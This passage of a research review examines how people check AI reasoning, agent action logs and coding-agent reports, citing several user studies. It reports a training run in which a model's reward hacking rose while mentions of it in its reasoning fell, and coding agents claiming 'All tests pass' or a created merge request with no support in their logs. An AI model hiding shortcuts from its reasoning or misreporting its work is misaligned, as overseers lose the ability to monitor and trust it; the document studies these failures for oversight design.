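However, a step can score low on this measure even when the answer depends on it. The answer to the bathroom problem depends on 10 × 6 = 60, but almost any attempt would include that step, so writing it would barely change the chance of reaching the final answer, and its score would be close to zero.

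### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

Training can make reasoning less faithful. Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

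Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought shortcuts were becoming less common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and the penalised model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that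 trained its models to write reasoning that users find reassuring could have a similar problem.

### Summaries and late citations

When a chat product shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, something that influenced the answer may be missing because the reasoning trace omitted it or because the summary did. For example, if traces mention an influential hint 60% of the time and summaries keep half of those mentions, users see the hint mentioned 30% of the time. Even an accurate summary can misrepresent how the model reached its answer if the trace was unfaithful.

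Young's results suggest that final answers can omit much of what appears in the reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are shorter and some of the reasoning only repeats the hint's words. Either way, a user who reads only the answer misses most of these mentions. Young didn't test summaries, which could keep more or fewer of them depending on what the company tells the summarising model to include.

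Future models may also do more of their computation outside the text, in which case even a complete and accurate transcript would explain less of the answer. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

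Citations raise the same problem, because a system can write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), distinguish correct citations, which support the statement, from faithful ones, which the model used to produce it. One way to test for faithfulness is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. Citations added after the answer was written may be why Agnoli and colleagues found that better-supported health summaries were no better medically.

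For a plain fact, a correct citation may be enough, whatever source the model used to produce the answer. If a reliable, up-to-date page gives the youth price, the family can use it. But a page found after the answer was produced may only repeat the model's mistake. Suppose the model produces last year's price from its training data, then cites an old blog post with the same figure. The link works and the passage matches, but the price is out of date. The family would learn more from the aquarium's own price page.

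## Checking an agent's finished work from its record of actions

An action trace avoids some of the faithfulness problems of written reasoning because ordinary software, not the model, records the pages, clicks and screenshots. A parent who wants to know where a youth price came from can look at the page the agent had open, but it is hard to find that page among everything else the agent did.

*HANSEL* measured how much there is to look through in the full logs of agents attempting 96 web tasks. Reading them took about 20 hours. The agents took 12.3 steps per task on average, where a step is one round of looking at the page, deciding what to do and doing it. Only 3.1 of those steps held anything a person would need to check the answer, such as a search term, a filter or a price. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Checking was worthwhile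 because the two models in the logs had scored only about 40% on these kinds of task. Both are now old, and newer agents make fewer mistakes but also take on longer jobs.

Users often see little of an agent's work as it happens, so they may be seeing most of it for the first time when they review it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interviews showed little live watching and more review afterwards. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also tended to step back as they gained confidence in an agent.

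### What people miss in an ordinary log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this kind of review, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI: the aquarium question, the pizza order, and a list of every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. The interface was already layered, with the agent's plan, summaries of groups of actions, and each action. Clicking an action opened its screenshot.

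The result was wrong in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. A log of actions is poorly suited to exposing this error because it has no entry for an action the agent never took.

Nine participants found the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. An estimated youth price doesn't seem wrong, so it wouldn't prompt them to look further. Others had doubts but didn't pursue them. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

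The agent's assumptions were also hard to guess. It treated the aquarium family as living outside Washington State but assumed Washington residency for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page instead of making residents tick a box. The agent seems to have taken whichever path needed the fewest clicks.

Some tasks had no single correct outcome. Because the aquarium's prices change from day to day, three participants wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. One of the three also noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes, and thought that was good enough. A reviewer who knows what the user wants is therefore useful even when the agent has made no mistake.

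### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Next, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising a finished run. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They could open screenshots from each summary, with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full trace was available beside it.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The citation design was a short paragraph about the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the screenshots. The specification design listed *requirements*, the conditions that must hold for the answer to be right, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. A second list gave *assumptions*, choices that affected the answer but were hard to list in advance.

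For the aquarium question, the requirements might include finding the current price of a youth ticket. The assumptions might be that the family lives outside the state and won't bring guests. An empty box beside the youth price would warn the family about that figure, which the agent had estimated.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
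| Right answers accepted | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average minutes per task | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The lists did best, but the evidence for them is weak. They beat the flowchart by only six judgements, and each design had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the lists may have been easier to find. Participants also spent longest with the lists and went back to the full trace more often (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citations), which could explain part of the gain. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information to confirm" as correct.

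### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

The most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A sensible plan can still fail in execution. A flowchart of a good plan for the aquarium question looks much the same whether the agent found the youth price or made one up. Either way, a reader who asks whether they would have done it like this will say yes.

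Asking that question does catch some errors. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewers had children, as the task required. An overview of the process can reveal that the agent skipped a whole step or used the wrong website, but it is much worse at revealing that the agent took the right step and got the wrong number from it.

The presence of evidence could similarly reassure people. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see support for each condition they had thought of. When several screenshots supported one point, some people didn't open them all.

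A requirement list prompts the reader to check whether each condition holds, which is closer to the question that matters. One participant ranked the lists first because only they showed what the agent had failed to find. But several people felt lost without the order of events, and one called the lists "not intuitive at all". Participants who ranked the designs by how well they supported checking put the full trace first on average, although it came last for overall preference.

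Wu and colleagues got a better result with Trace2Flow, a system that turns a finished run into a diagram whose boxes open to show each step's inputs and outputs. Users can also change a step and run it again. Twenty regular users of AI agents understood the runs better and detected more errors with the diagram than without it.

This doesn't contradict the flowchart result, because Wu and colleagues compared their graph with no graph rather than with a checklist. Every run they showed contained an error, so the study couldn't measure whether the graph made people reject good work. Checks succeeded mainly when participants compared several sources of evidence. The graph may have helped by leading people to the inputs and outputs, which a diagram of the process can't replace.

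### A faster check that caught no more errors

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the lists with the trace. Selecting a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements had a green tick if the agent had met them, a yellow question mark if it hadn't found enough information, and a red cross if something contradicted them.

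Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the runs had ended in a wrong answer. The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | With linked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
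| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the ordinary trace. The whole gain in accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

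With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were more confident if it was right, so doubt was a useful sign that they should look again. With the lists, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong, so their confidence was less informative.

These figures are uncertain because each average for accepting a wrong answer comes from 11 judgements. The study's 95% interval for the rise in confidence in those cases runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved when catching errors includes zero. The study is too small to show that the lists make people faster, or to rule out that they help people catch errors.

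The researchers suspect that the green ticks added to the false confidence. They had prepared the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick, which made it look as though someone had checked it. One participant complained that a tick seemed "100% confident". Participants also tended to check the parts with clear answers, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

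The setting may also have hidden a benefit of the lists. Participants could use a browser freely for about five minutes per task, and many did the task themselves. People willing to do that need little help from the interface. The lists might make more difference to people with less time, though those people might also be the most likely to count the ticks and check nothing further.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

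HANSEL takes people to the evidence more directly. It works on a finished log in three steps:

1. Software divides the log into the pages the agent visited, grouping consecutive steps at the same web address.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the question, the answer and the log, and picks out the pages and passages behind the answer.
3. Software reopens those pages in working browser windows, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the passages in red.

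An ordinary source link often can't reproduce what the agent saw, because it may open the page without the filters the agent applied. Suppose a student asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searches in nearby Highland Park. HANSEL reopens the listing page with the wrong location visible. The student can correct the location there without losing the student filter or the sorting by price.

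The model chooses pages well but misses some. Across the 96 tasks, human annotators marked 211 page visits as necessary for checking. The reported accuracy implies that the model found about 182 of them and added 45 unnecessary ones. Missing a page is worse than adding one, because the error may be on the missing page, while an unnecessary page only takes the user a little time to read.

In a test of HANSEL, fourteen people each did eight tasks, using it for four. For the other four, they had the agent's answer and links to its sources. They had the full log for all eight. The agent was wrong on four of the eight tasks, where participants had to notice the mistake and submit the correct answer.

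| | Answer and links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correctly completed task | 167.7 | 130.4 |
| Correct answers submitted | 75.0% (42 of 56) | 82.1% (46 of 56) |
| When the agent was right | 89.3% (25 of 28) | 96.4% (27 of 28) |
| When the agent was wrong | 60.7% (17 of 28) | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is the best-supported result, and it stays about the same when the calculation includes the tasks people got wrong. Recordings of the sessions suggest that people were slower with ordinary links because they went back and forth between the log and a browser, and some repeated the agent's filters one by one. With HANSEL, they completed half of their correct tasks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 without it. They also found the work less demanding with HANSEL.

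The difference in accuracy, four answers out of 56, was not statistically significant, and a study of 14 people is too small to distinguish a modest improvement from none. Confidence still rose by more than a point. Some participants used the reopened pages to start their own check. Others made the same "reasonable process" mistake despite having better evidence on the screen, mainly looking at whether the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepting its answer.

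The participants had more reason to check than most users would, because a researcher was present throughout and the instructions asked for correct answers. Even so, they submitted a wrong answer in 9 of the 28 cases where they used HANSEL and the agent had made a mistake.

HANSEL also instructs the model to leave out abandoned plans and pages that blocked the agent. This keeps the display short, but in the aquarium task the failed search for a youth price is the most important thing to know. The display can reveal a complete lack of evidence. For example, one agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a Philadelphia museum from its own "domain knowledge", so HANSEL would have no page to show. But if an answer uses three real prices and one estimate, the user sees several genuine pages and has to notice that one is missing. A requirement list would make that gap easier to see.

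### What the agent's own report leaves out

Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they did, and many developers read that first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects.

The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. This is not a fault in itself, because a useful report has to leave out most of the log. But the share was only 1.6 percentage points lower in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a developer can't treat a report that mentions unusually few actions as a warning.

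Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They sorted plans, actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

drift = share of the report that matches the plan − share of the report that matches the log

where the matching items must come in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It actually reads, edits, reads again and edits again, then reports that it read, edited and ran the tests. All of the report matches the plan but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

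Drift was zero in the median session and rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation follows from how drift is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift can't be above zero. In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report matched the plan better than the log. This result is more informative because the calculation doesn't guarantee it. But it doesn't show that the reports were false, because the six types are too coarse to distinguish running a test from running a text search.

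In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the only commands it had run in that session were text searches through the test files. In another, the agent said it had created a request to merge its code, but the log contained only commands for inspecting earlier work. Such claims could still be true, for example if someone had run the tests outside the session, but nothing in the log supports them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified.

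Automating those marks may be difficult. The researchers had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims for which the human coder found no support, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A product with requirement lists would need a similar judge to add the ticks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed by hand. A stronger model might do better, but a lenient one would tick requirements that the agent hadn't met.

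### Checks that could not have found the error

A developer who doubts the report can test the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how such tests go wrong. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error that the built-in tests didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

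Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. Most of them had checked something, but the checks fell short at different points:

| How far the participant got | Silent errors (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the built-in tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two errors without a targeted check.)

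The largest loss came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. It would pass a test with only charges, but fail one with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund, because it would give a total of $50 instead of zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the error but didn't realise what the result meant.

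People who missed an error were usually confident, giving a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that the effect fades quickly. The overall share of silent errors fixed also depends heavily on the tasks chosen, since participants fixed 8% in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

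Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should show what the passing tests establish and which requirements remain untested. The result would be a list of requirements ticked off based on tests rather than the agent's account. Nobody in the study used such a list, so we don't know whether it would help.

### Acting before the work is finished

A person who reviews an agent's work only at the end can't stop it from sending an email or buying a ticket along the way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

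Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on a plan, but the choice of strategy had a less reliable effect on whether people could step in and correct a problem once it was visible. Interviews suggested that stepping in depended partly on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

A plan shown in advance can't reveal every problem either. The aquarium agent estimates the youth price only after its search fails, so its plan wouldn't include an estimate.

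## Letting users ask, and making them think first

Instead of searching a log for the youth price, the parents with the aquarium question could ask the agent where the price came from. An accurate reply would reveal that it was an estimate. They could also ask how much the passes would save over three visits instead of four. The agent would then multiply the same estimate by three, and the new figure would look as reliable as the old one.

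Users can reach deeper layers of an explanation by asking follow-up questions, trying what-if changes or chatting about it, but they have to think of the right question. Other interfaces require users to do something, such as give an initial answer, pause, or answer a question about the AI's reasoning.

### Talking to an explanation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether a chat helps people understand and judge an AI system's advice. The 306 participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts about each, such as income and credit history. They made each decision alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time.

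One group saw only the prediction. Others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including the facts that mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a what-if tool for editing the applicant's details. One group reached these through a dashboard with tabs, another through a scripted chat with buttons, and another by typing questions to GPT-4. (A further group had a variant of the scripted chat, discussed below.)

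| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average minutes in the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

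People who had been right when the AI was wrong usually gave up their answer if they had explanations to explore. This happened most often with the GPT-4 chat, significantly more often than with the dashboard. Each participant saw only about three wrong predictions, so the percentages are rough. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and someone who copied the AI every time would have been more accurate than any group.

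The paper's abstract says the chat improved understanding, but its own test found no significant difference between the scripted chat and the dashboard. He and colleagues also compared the three facts people called most important with those that most influenced the model. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the model's significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations. The GPT-4 group didn't report the most trust, so a trust questionnaire wouldn't have shown how heavily its members relied on the AI.

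He et al. attribute this to the illusion of explanatory depth, but a simpler reason may be that people could learn how the model worked and still have no way to check its answer. Changing an applicant's income in the what-if tool shows what the model would predict at that income, but not whether the actual applicant will repay.

### A friendly chatbot and a button for checking

In the loan experiment, the chat explained a prediction that people had already seen. When the chat is also the source of the information, its tone can affect what people believe. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got false information in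 reply, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This fits the earlier finding by Yazan and colleagues that a friendly chatbot made people agree more with wrong answers.

Liao and Sundar also varied the help people got with checking. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to press a verification button before they could continue, some could choose whether to press one, and some had no help. Nearly half of those who had the choice pressed the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who just saw the icon.

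That is far above the 1% of visits in which Google users opened a source, but these participants asked only one question and believed they were testing the product. Those who chose to check may also have already been more sceptical. The compulsory button is a fairer test because everyone in that group had to press it, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the buttons helped people tell good answers from bad ones or made them doubt everything.

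Conversation can also correct false beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in false claims but gave them no lasting skill at judging new ones. In both studies, people moved towards what the chatbot told them, which helps only when the chatbot is right.

### Thinking before the answer appears

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think for themselves before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it for AI advice in three ways:

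- **Commit first:** people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** people looked at a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- **Ask for it:** people saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button.

The experiment's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table covers the choice of ingredient.

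| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first cut overreliance on the AI by a quarter, and the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. But on meals where the AI was misleading, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

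People caught more errors, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The experiment didn't test that drop directly, and it could be due to chance. If the drop is real, and people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, making them think first would lower their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. It would still be the better design for someone who mainly wants to avoid following a wrong suggestion.

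People rated the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though not significantly. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less did better when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both the high and low halves of the sample find the right ingredient. On the full task, which included the replacement, it raised accuracy on those meals from 2% to 11% for people with a high need for cognition. The rest rose only from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant gain. Only the high group liked and trusted forcing significantly less than the ordinary displays. The researchers suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking less may need stricter forcing, and might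 accept it.

Forcing users to think doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to make them think failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking.

### Six kinds of support for choosing a meal

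In Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), *Engaging with AI*, 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. For each question, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, answered again after seeing it, and answered a third time with one of six kinds of support.

That gave them limited protection. They were about as likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong as to correct a wrong one when it was right. After seeing the AI's suggestion, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They corrected themselves in 200 of the 481 cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

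The six kinds of support were a written explanation, a visual one that marked what the AI had looked at, confidence levels for the AI and the user, a request for the user to estimate both levels, questions from the AI about its suggestion, and a chart of how well the AI and the user had done so far. Each group had only 18 people.

Confidence levels helped most consistently. They significantly raised both accuracy and participants' ability to tell when to follow the AI, and they took little effort to read. Questions from the AI didn't significantly improve accuracy, and participants rated them among the least easy and least useful forms of support.

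The paper is inconsistent about much of what else it found. According to its text, the AI's questions significantly reduced trust, but in its table the performance chart did. According to one passage, the questions improved people's judgement of when to rely on the AI, and according to another, they did the reverse. Two passages also conflict on whether visual explanations raised accuracy. The study is reasonable evidence for showing confidence levels but doesn't show whether questions help.

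The questions also came late, after participants had already answered twice. One person in the group that estimated confidence levels said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase". A question might have more effect if it came before people saw the AI's answer, or if it pointed to something specific in the reasoning.

### Questions about a plan

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more specific questions. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing app reviews or tidying council meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

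One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in including it. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just pressed "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted a missed error as overreliance.

People who looked for assumptions overrelied significantly less than people who answered the what-if question, but they found their question less helpful than the what-if group found theirs. Mental load was similar across groups. The simple comparisons don't support the paper's claim that the assumptions question reduced overreliance, because neither question differed significantly from having no question.

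A regression in the same paper appears to show that the assumptions question did harm, with less than half the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. But the regression ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results. It also shows that people were more accurate on tasks with errors, while the raw results show they were less accurate. The most likely explanation is that the regression counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement, and the evidence that it helps is stronger than the simple comparisons suggest.

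The assumptions question may also have worked better because it was more concrete. GPT-4o wrote possible answers to it for each step, while the what-if question used the same template every time. The aquarium family would probably find "What has the agent assumed about where you live?" easier to answer than "What would happen if this step failed?"

*Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes clarifying questions like those in Hippo, which collect the user's preferences before the AI answers, from questions that prompt users to reason about an answer. A clarifying question couldn't prevent the error in the youth price, because the family doesn't know the price either.

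### Critiques beside the AI's text

An interface can also raise doubts for the user. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes that AI should act as a "provocateur" that criticises people's work. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tried a version of this on the AI's own suggestions. Their tool helps people shortlist options, such as job applicants to interview, by suggesting factors to rank them by. It shows a critique of at most two sentences beside each factor. If the AI suggested ranking applicants by years of experience, the critique might be that this would penalise people who took time off to raise children.

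Drosos and colleagues had 24 people make shortlists with or without critiques. They found signs that the critiques made people think more critically, both about the task and about their own thinking. People's responses depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they felt responsible for the result, and whether the critique suggested something they could do. The study examined how people experienced the critiques and doesn't establish whether the critiques improved the shortlists.

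A later paper, *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), takes such results as evidence that short critiques can increase scrutiny. That's a fair reading, but more scrutiny doesn't always mean fewer errors. The critiques are also AI-generated, so people could accept a bad critique as readily as a bad suggestion.

An AI may help people more by asking questions than by giving explanations. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people were better at spotting flawed reasoning when the AI framed its explanation as a question. Critical Inker applies this to people's own essays. One version highlights logical flaws and explains them. In the other, a chatbot asks about one flaw at a time and adds a reminder to the text only after the writer has put the problem into words.

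Only seven people tried the tool, and the pilot didn't measure whether their arguments improved. One user said the chatbot "let me think for myself", while another complained that it asked a question the next few sentences had already answered. In a test, the underlying model judged 87 of 100 short arguments correctly. At that error rate, a chatbot would sometimes send writers looking for a flaw that isn't there.

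### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs leave the AI's recommendation in place and try to make people question it. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues for a larger change, called *evaluative AI*, in which the system would show the evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the usual approach "recommend and defend" and gives a medical example of the alternative. For a patch of skin, a doctor would see several plausible conditions, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with the evidence for and against each, rather than a single diagnosis.

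Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices. Participants judged whether a house had a low, medium or high price from six facts, such as its age, location and quality of construction. The system measured how strongly each fact supported each price level with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact, if the option is true) / P(fact, if it is false)]

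Suppose 30% of low-priced houses and 10% of other houses are more than 80 years old. For a house of that age, the weight for "low price" is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the option, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference.

The experiment had 302 participants and 12 houses, and the AI was wrong about six of the houses. The first group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. The second saw the same evidence without the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, with no recommendation.

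| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the answer accounted for the entire drop in agreement with wrong answers. But on its own it also made people miss many right answers, presumably because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was about. Showing the evidence for every option recovered most of those right answers without restoring the overreliance.

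The Brier score also improved slightly, which did not happen with reasoning traces in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. But all three groups still scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence.

The AI was wrong half the time, which favours hiding its answer. If it were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, those who saw its answer would be right at least 78% of the time, while those who saw evidence for every option would be right at most 74%. The 2023 proposal acknowledges that recommendations may be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

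People can also follow misleading evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and all the participants chose medium. Le and colleagues call such evidence deceptive. Even a person who weighs it carefully will get the wrong answer unless they have knowledge about houses that the system lacks.

The variant of the scripted chat in He and colleagues' loan experiment borrowed from this approach by comparing the facts behind people's first decision with the facts that influenced the AI's prediction. It did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance over the ordinary scripted chat. But participants could still see the AI's prediction, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a system withholds it.

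### Saving the interruption for doubtful answers

A compulsory pause takes time on every answer, including the right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and the interface imposes a 30-second wait before each. The waits add up to 50 minutes. If forcing raises the share of errors that people correct from 8% to 27%, as it did for ingredients in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people will correct about one more error. By the checking inequality, the waiting is worthwhile only if that error would have done more harm than the loss of 50 minutes, even before counting any right answers that people reject.

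In response, Buçinca and colleagues propose interrupting people only when it is likely to improve the decision, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. Suppose the system makes users wait only on its ten least certain answers, which include three of the five errors. The waits now take five minutes in total and lead to about 0.6 extra corrections, or roughly nine minutes per correction. But the other two errors appear without a wait, which users may take as a sign that those answers are safe. The experiments described here applied forcing to every answer, so they can't show whether selective forcing keeps the benefits.

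An AI's low confidence can be a useful signal. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI got only 46 right. When people saw its top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of overreliance, but overreliance should have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, and there was no sign of a drop.

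High stakes can also justify an interruption, especially just before an action that is hard to undo. Some triggers don't depend on the AI's confidence. For example, if the aquarium agent's log contains no youth price, the software could stop before buying the passes, open the aquarium's price page and ask the parents to enter the price.
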